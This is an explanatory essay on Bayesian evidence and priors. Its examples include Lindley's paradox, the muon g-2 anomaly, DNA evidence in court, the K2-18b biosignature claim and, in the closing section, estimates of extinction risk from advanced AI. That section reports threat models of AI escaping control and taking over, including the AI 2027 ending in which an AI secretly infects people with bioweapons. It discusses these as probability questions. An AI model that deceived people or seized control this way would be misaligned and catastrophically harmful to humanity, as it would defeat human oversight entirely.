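With enough data, a five-sigma result can be evidence that nothing new is there. The statistician Harold Jeffreys noticed in 1939 that p-values and Bayes factors respond differently to the amount of data, and Lindley showed in 1957 how widely they could diverge. Suppose a coin is either exactly fair or has an unknown probability of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The table shows runs of tosses in which the number of heads is five standard deviations above half.

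| Tosses | Heads | Share of heads | Bayes factor for a biased coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 75% | 52,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,250 | 52.5% | 3,400 |
| 1 million | 502,500 | 50.25% | 340 |
| 10 billion | 5,000,250,000 | 50.0025% | 3.4 |
| 1 trillion | 500,002,500,000 | 50.00025% | 0.34 |

A fair coin would produce each of these results about equally rarely, but the last one favours a fair coin by three to one. After a trillion tosses, the best-fitting bias still makes the result 268,000 times as probable as a fair coin does. But only about one part in 800,000 of the prior probability was on biases close enough to predict it, so the hypothesis that the coin is biased makes the result only about a third (268,000/800,000) as probable as a fair coin does.

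A person who thought any bias was likely to be tiny would reach a different conclusion. If all the weight were on biases within a ten-thousandth of one half, the last result would favour a biased coin by more than 1,000 to one. The statistician Maurice Bartlett pointed out in 1957 that Lindley's answer is much more arbitrary because it depends on the range over which the weight is spread. More data would not remove this dependence.

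Lyons illustrates the paradox with event counts. One hypothesis predicts one event and another predicts ten. If physicists observe ten, the result is 5.2 sigma from the first hypothesis and favours the second by about 1.2 million to one. They then collect ten times as much data, so the predictions become 10 and 100, and observe 31 events. This result is 5.3 sigma from the first hypothesis, yet favours it by 120 million to one.

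Cousins denies that such cases are examples of the paradox, because both hypotheses make a definite prediction and there are no weights to choose. But the second result shows why rejecting one hypothesis is no reason to accept its rival. If the rival were true, the chance of seeing 31 events or fewer would be below one in a quadrillion, so a sensible physicist would suspect that both hypotheses were wrong.

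Some statisticians think the paradox hardly matters in practice, because nobody believes that an effect is exactly zero. Cousins replies that physicists often do believe this, or something very close to it. His example is a 1980s experiment that looked for the decay of a particle called the long-lived neutral kaon into a muon and an electron. Earlier experiments had ruled out rates above one decay in 100 million, and the new one was proposed to look for rates down to one in a trillion. Cousins thought there was perhaps a 1% chance of a new force that would cause such decays, with rates on a scale of about one in 100 million.

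The experiment found no such decays, but suppose it had found a five-sigma signal with an error of one in a trillion. If every rate up to one in 100 million gets equal weight, the Bayes factor for the new force is about 67, and the force's probability rises from 1% to 40%. If instead each factor of ten in the rate gets equal weight, from one in a trillion to one in 100 million, the Bayes factor is about 15,000 and the probability rises to over 99%. Cousins says that many physicists think in factors of ten, but he is not sure that their beliefs are distributed that way.

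### The muon's magnetism

A muon is a heavier relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet. The simplest quantum theory gives the strength of this magnet, g, as exactly 2. Particles that briefly appear and disappear around the muon make g slightly larger, and physicists calculate the fractional excess, (g − 2)/2, to be about 0.00116592. Undiscovered particles would contribute too, so a mismatch between the measured and calculated values could be a sign of them. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, say that in most theories the muon is about 43,000 times as sensitive to heavy new particles as the electron is.

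An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States found a larger excess than theorists had calculated. As the calculations improved, the gap grew to about 3.5 sigma. Fermilab, another American laboratory, then built a more precise experiment, and its first result strongly confirmed Brookhaven's. According to *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026), the older prediction was about four standard deviations below the measured value. Lyons had suggested a threshold of four sigma for this claim.

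Fermilab announced its final value, which was more than four times as precise as Brookhaven's, in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025). By then the prediction had changed. The hardest part to calculate comes from particles affected by the strong force, which binds quarks together. In 2020 an international group of theorists, the Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, derived this part from measurements of collisions between electrons and positrons. In 2025 the group instead used lattice calculations, in which computers simulate the strong force on a grid of points in space and time. *Precision Muon Physics* (Gorringe, 2026) reports that this raised the largest strong-force contribution from 6,931 to 7,132, in units of 10⁻¹¹. The increase of 201 is five times the uncertainty of 40 that the theorists had given for the older figure.

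The table compares the combined Fermilab and Brookhaven measurement with the 2025 prediction and with a version of that prediction that uses the 2020 value for this contribution only.

| Strong-force contribution | Measured minus predicted | Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| 6,931 ± 40 (2020) | 239.5 | 5.4 |
| 7,132 ± 61 (2025) | 38.5 | 0.6 |

With the older contribution, the final measurement would have passed both the five-sigma threshold and Lyons's lower one. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) concludes that one of the most prominent signs of physics beyond the Standard Model "has disappeared". In *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (2026), Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues say their lattice calculation eliminated the discrepancy.

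Theorists have still not explained why the two methods disagree, and Aguillard and colleagues say they must do so before anyone can make a firm comparison with the measurement. A newer collider experiment, CMD-3, conflicts with the earlier ones, so the collision data no longer give one clear answer. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, calculated a smaller strong-force term and found it 4.6 sigma from estimates based on the collision data without CMD-3. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* attributes most of the disagreement to a missing correction in the collision data. If the older data turned out to be right, the anomaly would return.

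The measurement held up well. Fermilab stored about 21 times as many muons as Brookhaven, and its team settled its corrections before unblinding the final result. But the physicists compared their measurements with the same prediction, and measuring the muon more carefully could not correct an error in that prediction. If there was one chance in 20 that the prediction was too low by about the size of the gap, the likelihood ratio for new particles could not exceed 20, whether the gap was four sigma or 5.4.

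### One threshold or several

A threshold that depends on the prior seems open to prejudice. Physicists could protect an accepted theory by demanding more evidence against it, and people with different priors would demand different amounts. The statistician José Bernardo similarly objects to Bayes factors that put a lump of probability on "no effect", because they mix evidence from the data with strong prior beliefs. Bayarri and colleagues acknowledge that many scientists are uneasy about such subjective choices. A fixed five-sigma threshold is the same for everyone, and nobody can raise it after seeing an unwelcome result.

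But a five-sigma result does not make every claim equally probable. Even with the largest Bayes factor that the p-value allows, 85,000, a claim with a prior probability of one in ten rises to 99.99%, while a claim with a prior of one in a million rises to only 8%. Calling both discoveries hides this difference. Bayarri and colleagues conclude that researchers should use stricter thresholds for surprising effects. A fixed threshold does not prevent prejudice either, because physicists can still look much harder for faults in a result they dislike than in one they expected.

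Lower thresholds for expected results need more care. Suppose physicists are 99% sure that collisions produce single top quarks. A three-sigma signal could raise this to 99.98%, but nearly all of that confidence was there before the experiment. If they then announce a discovery, readers may think the data established something the physicists had mostly assumed. Writing down the threshold and the reasons for it before collecting data would stop anyone from adjusting it afterwards, but it would not help if everyone in the field shared a mistaken prior.

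Varying the threshold makes sense for dealing with chance, but the muon's magnetism shows the limits of this approach. Lyons suggested four sigma, apparently because there was only one place to look, although he listed the claim as surprising and systematic error as a concern. As with OPERA, a higher threshold would not have helped, because somebody had to calculate the prediction by another method to find out whether it was wrong.

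Lyons also considers abolishing the threshold and quoting the p-values. The difference between 4.9 and 5 sigma would then matter less, and readers would notice the difference between 5 and 8. He suspects that physicists would not accept this, because they would still want to know whether something was a discovery.

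## Reporting evidence without a prior

If physicists abolished the five-sigma threshold, they would still have to decide what to publish in its place. One proposal is that experts in any field should state how strong their evidence is and leave the prior to the reader. Bayarri and colleagues recommend this for science because people's opinions about a hypothesis differ much more than their interpretations of an experiment.

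They propose that researchers publish two ratios. The first, calculated before the experiment, is the chance of a significant result if the effect is real divided by the chance of one if it is not. If these chances are 25% and 5%, the ratio is only 5, so learning only that the result was significant would be weak evidence for the effect. The second, published after the experiment, is the Bayes factor for the data they actually got. Unlike a p-value, it does not depend on when the researchers decided to stop collecting data. Someone who keeps testing until the p-value falls below 0.05 will eventually succeed even if there is no effect. But the decision to stop multiplies the probability of the data by the same amount under both hypotheses, so it cancels out of the Bayes factor.

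### A DNA match in court

Suppose police find blood at a burglary, its DNA profile matches a suspect's, and one person in a million has that profile. A match is certain if the suspect left the blood and has a probability of one in a million if an unrelated stranger did, so the likelihood ratio is a million. The DNA analyst reports this number, and the jurors, who have heard the rest of the case, supply the prior.

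The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude, because only one person in a million would match, that there is only one chance in a million that somebody else left the blood. This confuses the probability of a match if somebody else left the blood with the probability that somebody else left it, given the match. Suppose two million people could have left the blood and nothing else points to the suspect. About two of the others will have the same profile, so the probability that the blood is his is about one in three. In odds, the prior of 1 to 1,999,999 multiplied by the likelihood ratio of a million is about 1 to 2. If other evidence had reduced the possible sources to 100 people, the odds would be about 10,000 to 1 that the blood was his.

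Defence lawyers can make the opposite mistake by arguing that the match means little because two other people would also match, even though it has raised the probability from one in two million to one in three. Bayes's rule gives the prosecutor's figure to someone who starts from even odds, as if the suspect and one particular stranger were the only candidates. A juror who hears the likelihood ratio and does not think about a prior may assume even odds without noticing.

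Courts and forensic institutes have tried to prevent this. In 1996 the English Court of Appeal ruled that an expert may tell the jury how rare a profile is and roughly how many people in the country share it, but not how likely it is that the defendant left the stain. A 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes requires analysts to assess their findings under at least two competing propositions, usually one from each side. They must report how probable the findings are under each proposition, and never how probable the propositions are. They express the result as a likelihood ratio, or in words from a scale tied to likelihood ratios.

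English judges have been less willing to help jurors with the other half of the calculation. In another 1996 case, a defence expert taught a jury to use Bayes's rule to combine the DNA evidence with the rest of the evidence. The Court of Appeal objected, saying this distracted jurors from their proper task. Jurors therefore receive a number that is useful only for multiplying prior odds, but nobody shows them how to do that.

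A likelihood ratio also depends on the rival explanation. The ratio of a million compares the suspect with an unrelated stranger, but a brother would be far more likely to match. If the laboratory also had a one in 10,000 chance of producing a false match by mixing up samples, the ratio would fall to about 9,900. With two million possible sources, the probability that the blood was the suspect's would then be about 0.5%. Even if the blood is his, he may have left it on another day, and assessing that possibility requires a different pair of propositions.

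### What a sceptic would have to believe

Jurors who cannot settle on a prior can still calculate the prior odds they would need by dividing the posterior odds they want by the likelihood ratio. Statisticians call this reverse-Bayes analysis. According to *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021), the British statistician I. J. Good proposed it in 1950.

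| Bayes factor | Prior needed to reach 50% | Prior needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 66% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 53,000 |

A Bayes factor of 100 raises any prior above about 1% to a posterior above 50%. Readers who start at 10% and 90% end at 92% and 99.9%, so they can agree that the claim is probably true without agreeing on a prior. This conclusion is prior-robust, meaning it holds for every prior in a stated reasonable range, here 10% to 90%. The stronger conclusion that the claim is at least 95% probable is not robust over that range, because the first reader ends at 92%.

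Good's example was extrasensory perception. If somebody guesses 20 random digits in a row, the likelihood ratio favouring the ability over chance is 10²⁰, so anyone whose prior odds were above one in 10²⁰ would have to think the ability more likely than not. After three correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds were below one in 1,000 could still reject it. Imagining the result is enough to discover how sceptical one is, so Good did not need to run the experiment. Jaynes approved of the method, but his discussion of Mrs Stewart shows that he would have suspected a trick after 20 correct digits.

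Held and colleagues apply a fuller version to RECOVERY, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments. In the data they use, 95 of 324 patients who received a corticosteroid, a drug that reduces inflammation, died, compared with 283 of 683 patients who did not receive it. The odds of death were 95 to 229 with the drug and 283 to 400 without it, which gives an odds ratio of 0.59 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.78). A ratio of 1 would mean no effect.

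A sceptic here is someone whose prior is a bell curve centred on no effect. A narrower curve means the sceptic is surer that any effect is small. Bayes's rule averages the sceptic's "no effect" and the trial's result, weighting each by its precision. Held and colleagues looked for the widest curve that would leave the sceptic's final 95% interval just touching no effect. A sceptic with that prior was 95% sure before the trial that the odds ratio for death lay between 0.84 and 1.19. Anyone who thought the drug might well cut the odds of death by more than 16% should therefore find the trial convincing.

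They also express the sceptic's prior as an imaginary earlier trial. It would need about 1,040 patients and 389 deaths in each group, and so about twice as many patients as the RECOVERY data. Calling the result unconvincing therefore amounts to claiming as much prior knowledge as a large trial showing no difference would provide. To find the combined result of seven trials unconvincing, the sceptic must doubt that the drug could cut the odds by more than 12%. Making that combined result non-significant would take 20 unpublished trials of average precision with no effect on average.

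In this analysis, the sceptic is "unconvinced" only in the narrow sense that their final 95% interval would just touch no effect. They would still estimate a 14% cut in the odds of death and a 97.5% probability that the drug helps, so they would have no good reason to withhold a cheap drug.

The method also works on inconclusive results. REMAP-CAP, a smaller trial of the same kind of drug, found a ratio of 0.71 with an interval that included no effect. Held and colleagues calculate that people who believe the drug works can treat this result as credible support if outside evidence points to a cut in the odds of death of anywhere from 0% to 85%. The range is wide because the trial was too small to rule much out, and its result is not evidence that the drug does nothing.

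Some statisticians object that working backwards lets people choose whatever prior produces the conclusion they like. Held and colleagues answer that one must then defend the prior against existing knowledge. This is fair when such knowledge exists. For findings without it, they propose a test that uses only the data. A finding is "intrinsically credible" if it conflicts with the sceptical prior needed to make it unconvincing. At the usual 5% level this requires a p-value of 0.0056 or less. RECOVERY passes easily, but so would the ninth of Bem's precognition experiments, with a p-value of 0.004. The test ignores how strange a claim is, so it cannot replace the prior for an extraordinary claim.

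### Dimethyl sulphide on K2-18b

K2-18b is a planet with about 8.6 times Earth's mass. It orbits a small, cool star at a distance where liquid water might exist. When it passes in front of the star, gases in its atmosphere absorb starlight at particular wavelengths. In April 2024 the James Webb Space Telescope observed one of these transits in the mid-infrared for nearly six hours.

*New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues, 2025) reported that the planet's spectrum showed dimethyl sulphide, dimethyl disulphide or both, at three-sigma significance. On Earth only living things produce these gases in any quantity, mainly plankton and other marine organisms. The team thinks K2-18b may be covered by an ocean under a hydrogen-rich atmosphere. They said the finding needed more observations, and that laboratory work should look for ways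 to make the gases without life.

The team compared a model of the atmosphere that contained the two gases with the same model without them. The Bayes factor in favour of the gases was between about 17 and 68, depending on how the team processed the data. But the team had started with a model containing 20 molecules, in which the preference for including the two gases was only two sigma, a Bayes factor of about 2.5 on the scale astronomers use. It then dropped nearly all the other molecules, which the data did not require, and the preference rose to about three sigma. Using the same data to choose a model and to test it probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

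Other astronomers soon reanalysed the observations. *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025) combined the mid-infrared data with earlier near-infrared data from two other instruments, processed them in three ways, and found no statistically significant sign of either gas. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) attributes the signal to red noise, slow instrument drifts that can look like real features. The result also depended on how analysts grouped neighbouring wavelengths. Madhusudhan and colleagues' grouping favoured the gases, but 87.5% of analyses using the critics' preferred grouping did not.

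Madhusudhan and colleagues had foreseen both problems. They tried three group widths and got Bayes factors from 44 to 59, and allowing for one kind of drifting noise lowered the factor only from 59 to 45. The critics' results suggest that these checks covered too few of the possible choices. The near-infrared data also count against the signal, because the features there are more robust and much smaller.

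### Sigmas made from Bayes factors

The team got its "three sigma" by converting a Bayes factor. Researchers on planetary atmospheres usually do this because more people recognise sigmas. They invert the formula for the largest Bayes factor that a given p-value can represent, so a Bayes factor of 21 becomes a p-value of 0.003, or three sigma. The practice spread from *How to Distinguish between Cloudy Mini-Neptunes and Water/Volatile-Dominated Super-Earths* (2013), by Björn Benneke and Sara Seager.

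Benneke has since criticized this conversion of Bayes factors to sigma, arguing with Kipping in *Exoplaneteers Keep Overestimating Sigma Significances* (2025) that it makes modest evidence look strong. The University of Cambridge's press release on K2-18b explained three sigma as a 0.3% probability that the observations occurred by chance. The conversion equates three sigma with a Bayes factor of 21. For someone who starts from even odds, that Bayes factor leaves a probability of about 4.5% that the gases are absent, which is 15 times as high as 0.3%.

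The 2013 paper said that a Bayes factor of 21 corresponds to "at least" three sigma. Kipping and Benneke call this a slip for "at most". Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee (2025), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance*, reply that "at least" was correct, and they are right about the algebra. If a p-value of 0.003 can correspond to a Bayes factor of at most 21, then a result with a Bayes factor of 21 must have a p-value of 0.003 or less, or at least three sigma.

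They reject the conversion for a different reason. The formula applies to a p-value from a test of one fully specified hypothesis, and a model atmosphere with a dozen or more adjustable quantities is not fully specified. As an example, they made up data with a wave and a slight upward trend and calculated a Bayes factor of 2,465 in favour of the trend, which the conversion turned into 4.4 sigma. Two ordinary tests for a trend gave p-values of 0.02 and 0.03, little more than two sigma, although these tests were weaker because they ignored the wave.

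Both groups therefore want astronomers to stop converting. Kipping and Benneke would report "17:1" for the weakest of the K2-18b results. Thorngren and colleagues also allow a probability, and give 4.2% for the absence of both gases. The odds are better when readers disagree about the prior, because the 4.2% assumes a prior of one half. However, *Atmospheric retrieval evidence for water isotopologue HDO on exoplanet WASP-39b* (2026) still calls the conversion common practice and uses it, while warning that the usual version overstates the result.

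### Which conclusions hold for any reasonable prior

The Bayes factor of 17 to 68 measures the evidence for the gases, but the public wanted to know about life. Nobody has a base rate for life on other planets, since the Earth is the only inhabited one we know. But the evidence for life can't be stronger than the evidence for the gases. Even if life on K2-18b were certain to produce them and nothing else could, the data would be at most 68 times as probable with life as without it. The table assumes this most favourable case.

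| Prior for life on K2-18b | Highest posterior, Bayes factor 17.5 | Highest posterior, Bayes factor 68 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 15% | 41% |
| 10% | 66% | 88% |
| 50% | 95% | 98.6% |

This table supports nearly any conclusion, depending on the reader's prior, so "there is probably life on K2-18b" is not prior-robust. Two weaker conclusions are prior-robust, and they hold even if the team was right about the data. Nobody who started at even odds or lower should be 99% sure of life, and nobody who started below 1.4% should think it more likely than not. If the reanalyses are right that the data hardly favour the gases, the Bayes factor is close to 1, and all readers should keep roughly the probability they started with.

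Better data on the gases would not rule out an undiscovered non-biological process that makes them. Under the limit that *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* sets on arguing by elimination, the odds in favour of life can reach ten to one only if the probability of such a process is below 1 in 11. Anyone who claims to have found life is also claiming this, perhaps without realising it.

Chemists have identified several non-biological sources of oxygen, once the favourite sign of life, in recent years. Madhusudhan and colleagues consider such sources for their gases. Laboratory experiments have made both gases with ultraviolet light or electric discharges, and one comet contains dimethyl sulphide. They argue that neither source could maintain the concentration they inferred, which is at least 10 parts per million, compared with less than about one part per billion on Earth. This is a good argument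 against the known sources, but one would have to understand the chemistry of such a planet much better than anyone does now to put the probability of unknown ones below 9%.

### The priors that remain

Even if an expert leaves the prior for a hypothesis to the reader, the report still contains other priors, because a Bayes factor depends on weights of the kind that Bem and his critics disagreed about. When Thorngren and colleagues repeated their example with much wider weights on the slope, the wave and the other quantities, their estimates of these quantities hardly changed, but the Bayes factor for a trend fell from 2,465 to 9.89.

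The same thing happens with the RECOVERY data. With a bell curve of the most favourable width, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is 149. It falls to 10 for a sceptic who expects the odds ratio to lie between 0.8 and 1.24, and also if the curve is so wide that a drug which multiplied the odds of death by 500,000 would be unremarkable. Held and colleagues say that the wide curve represents ignorance, not scepticism. If an expert reported only "10 to 1", readers could not tell which curve the expert had used.

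Doctors can at least say which effects of a drug are plausible, but astronomers looking for a gas on a distant planet usually give equal weight to every factor of ten in its concentration, down to a lower limit that nobody knows how to choose. Publishing the Bayes factor for several sets of weights would show readers how much it depends on the weights. It would also help to publish the data in a form that lets others calculate the Bayes factor with their own weights.

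A reader also can't easily correct for a rival explanation that the expert left out. Jurors can judge an alibi, but they can't know how often a laboratory mixes up samples unless somebody tells them. Similarly, assessing the red noise in the K2-18b data required knowledge of the instrument. An expert who gives a likelihood ratio should therefore list the rival explanations included in it and estimate the probability of those left out.

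Leaving the prior to the reader works best when the reader knows more about it than the expert does. Jurors do, because they have heard the witnesses and the analyst has not. But few newspaper readers know more than an astronomer about how sulphur behaves in a hydrogen atmosphere. If astronomers give no prior for life, many readers will use even odds, or whatever the headline suggests. A more useful report would give a range of priors, with reasons, and the posterior for each end of the range.

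People who have to act need more than the likelihood ratio. Suppose that giving a patient a useless steroid does a tenth as much harm as withholding an effective one. A doctor should then give the steroid whenever the probability that it works is above 1 in 11, so the doctor needs a posterior, though only a rough one. Madhusudhan and colleagues estimated that another 8 to 24 hours of telescope time could raise their result to four or five sigma. An astronomer who gives life on K2-18b one chance in a thousand could still vote for the observations, perhaps with a different instrument in case the first one is at fault, but would have no reason to announce the discovery of life.

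## Which claim about advanced AI is extraordinary

People who worry that AI could wipe out humanity and people who doubt it often disagree about who has to prove their case. Doubters call extinction the extraordinary claim, because humanity has survived everything so far. Those who worry reply that the extraordinary claim is that people can live safely and indefinitely beside something much smarter than themselves.

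### Each side's extraordinary claim

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen doubts that AI will destroy humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a paper that breaks arguments about AI into separate premises, lists "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof" as a premise he states openly. It also lists an unstated premise, that the destruction of humanity by AI is an extraordinary claim. The unstated premise is the one his opponents would deny.

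Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* accepts that such possibilities deserve serious investigation, but applies the maxim to them. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, stands by his view that most scenarios of AI doom are "preposterous". In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a writer recalls growing up expecting nuclear war, then nuclear winter, then a climate catastrophe. Because he has survived, he is "a little skeptical" of the new warnings, though less than he was.

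Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, takes the opposite view. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* quotes his 2023 article in *Time*, where he wrote that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI in present conditions, "the obvious thing that would happen" is that everyone dies. He thought survival would require careful preparation and new science. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), joined the company's board in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as expecting that, without better alignment, "we will permanently lose control" of any superintelligence we build. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future (2026) thinks human disempowerment and extinction "could be more likely than not".

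A later post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, presents AI ruin as the ordinary claim and safe AI as the extreme one, for which nobody has extraordinary evidence. A commenter answered that everyone thinks their own conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so by that standard nobody's own claims would be extraordinary.

The commenter is right, and the same goes for Andreessen's unstated premise. Extinction is an extraordinary claim for someone who starts by giving it a probability of one in 10,000, and survival is extraordinary for someone who starts with extinction at 99.9%. For someone who starts with extinction at one in six, neither claim is extraordinary. People can use the maxim to work out how much evidence they would need to change their minds, but not to choose a starting probability.

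### Priors from one in 10,000 to one in six

One way to set a prior is to look for a reference class. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff collected several for superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence that surpasses people). Depending on how he combined them, the prior probability that it causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six. To reach even odds, someone starting at the low end needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9,999, and someone starting at the high end needs a ratio of 5.

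The table gives his average for each class over fifty years and the likelihood ratio needed from there.

| Reference class | Prior of extinction | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.005% | 2,100 | 18,600 |
| Incidents with existing AI systems | 0.07% | 155 | 1,390 |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 4.7 | 43 |
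| Threatening inventions of the past | 3.9% | 2.7 | 24 |
| Species facing a more intelligent newcomer | 6.7% | 1.5 | 14 |

The column for 10% matters because many people worried about AI claim no more than that. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the probability of extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios. Someone who starts at one in 10,000 needs a likelihood ratio of about 1,100 to reach 10%, while someone who starts at one in six is already above it.

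Each class has an obvious weakness. No asteroid has goals or plans, so the first class may be too reassuring. The last class includes species that died of disease or hunting, which may have little to do with AI, and no animal helped design humans as humans design AI. The record of human survival has another problem, which Freitas-Groff mentions for natural risks. Only survivors can look back at it, so they will find that humanity has never died out, whether the dangers were small or large.

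Even after we choose a class, the same facts about extinct animals can give very different priors. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans reached them. Freitas-Groff also considers the other great apes, which are intelligent too but have caused no extinctions that he knows of. Dividing the half among the eight species of great ape gives 6.25%, and dividing it among 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. Reaching even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 1 from a prior of 50%, 15 from 6.25% and about 900 from 0.11%.

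He calls the exercise rough and does not treat his priors as final. Critics of the method complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. He replies, rightly it seems, that some classes are more plausible than others, and that we can at least see which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. His figures also show that losing control is much less extraordinary than extinction, since his priors for how much of humanity's resources a superhuman AGI would come to control run from 5% to 60%.

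### How many outcomes there are

Someone who distrusts all these classes might divide their credence equally among the possible outcomes. The result then depends on how they list them.

Suppose three people each give equal probability to every outcome they list. The first lists two outcomes, that humanity survives advanced AI or that it does not, so extinction gets 50%. The second lists five: AI never surpasses people, it surpasses them but stays under control, it escapes control but leaves them alone, it takes over and they live on without power, or it kills everyone. Extinction gets 20%, and would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 to reach even odds. The third also lists five outcomes, but one is survival and the other four are extinction by engineered disease, war, the loss of farmland and sabotage of the power supply, so extinction gets 80%.

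None of them knows anything about AI that the others don't. Nobody would give rolling a six a probability of one half just because the outcomes can be divided into "six" and "not six". We know that the die's six faces are alike, so we divide the outcomes into six. Nobody knows of a similar symmetry among the futures of AI.

Few forecasters divide their credence so mechanically, but a question's wording can have a similar effect. A question that lists four ways to die and one way to live tends to get a higher estimate of the risk of death than one that does the reverse.

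### Scenarios that seem too specific

*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026) begins by quoting the ending of AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, an AI covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, secretly infects almost everybody with a dozen biological weapons, sets them off with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Each added detail makes a story less probable, as each added number does for a given lottery result. This ending is therefore very improbable, and anyone who offered it as the most likely course of events in every detail would be wrong.

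The probability of extinction is the sum over all the ways it could happen. If there are 200 separate scenarios and each has one chance in 2,000, the total is 10%. The LessWrong post makes this reply to optimists who reject one scenario at a time. A reader of From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* reached a low but positive estimate in this way, then wondered whether he had good reasons for each item or was only reluctant to write down a zero. This doubt is serious because Cromwell's rule requires only that each scenario have some probability. If that probability is one in a billion, 200 scenarios add up to one in 5 million.

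From the New World defends very low estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe with an analogy to coin tosses. The probability that 40 tossed coins all land heads is below one in a trillion, so a large system can make an outcome practically impossible. The calculation holds only if the tosses are independent. If one coin in 1,000 has two heads and the same coin is tossed 40 times, the probability of 40 heads is about one in 1,000. People disagree partly about whether the obstacles to an AI catastrophe are like separate coins or like one coin tossed repeatedly. A single flaw in how companies train AI could get past several safeguards at once.

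Worriers' own arguments can also be too specific. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) says that AI 2027 and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both depend on three links: AI rapidly improves itself, it becomes superintelligent, and its goals turn out to be lethal. If each link has a probability of 80% given the ones before it, the whole chain has a probability of 51%. At 50% each, the probability is 12.5%. The LessWrong post derives ruin from five "axioms", and at 80% each on the same basis, the probability that all five hold is 33%. Ruin could be more likely than these figures, because AI might cause it in some way that skips a step. A critic can also make a chain look weaker than it is by splitting it into more links and forgetting that each makes the next more likely. Someone who grants that AI will rapidly improve itself, for example, has already granted most of what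 superintelligence requires.

The same arithmetic applies to safety, since Yudkowsky describes survival as requiring several achievements in a row. A detailed story of how people and superintelligent machines live together for the next thousand years would be as improbable as the ending of AI 2027. Optimists can answer that there are many such stories, just as worriers say there are many ways humanity could go extinct. A fair comparison is between "humanity is extinct by 2070" and "humanity is not extinct by 2070", with no detailed story required of either side.

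### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic and argue that none of them works for extinction by AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, as car insurers do. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which cases they count, which is good enough for insurance. The choice of cases is harder for political events, and for AI, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no past cases are similar enough to help. They say we can't learn from the extinction of animals whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do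 this for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts show how rare large ones must be, and physics shows how large an asteroid must be to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The experts' median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the general forecasters' was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, and a follow-up study with 22 participants traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a similar spread in a survey of researchers. A quarter of them put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment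 at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it may be more likely to take up forecasting. They do not examine reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think people who cite high estimates to argue for government restrictions on AI should have to defend them. In a 2026 repost, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they say today's figures are "no more rigorous" than those of 2024. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel of experts who make forecasts about AI.

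They are right about false precision. A legislator who hears "10%" may take it for the kind of number an insurer produces. But a reader replied to the 2024 essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. The same essay says that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and it is hard to see how anyone can know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Freitas-Groff's range is too wide to give a policymaker a figure, but it seems to count against anyone who is nearly certain of extinction, or who puts the chance at one in a billion, unless they have a strong argument for going outside the range.

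People who decline to put a number on the risk of extinction by AI still have a prior. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with an alien landing, and ask whether we would believe two people who announced an 80% chance of one within ten years. As they say, we would ask for evidence. We would do so because we already think a landing is very improbable. The dispute is over whether extinction by AI is also very improbable.

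### What can count against a prior

If nobody can prove that a prior is right, there may still be ways to show that one is unreasonable.

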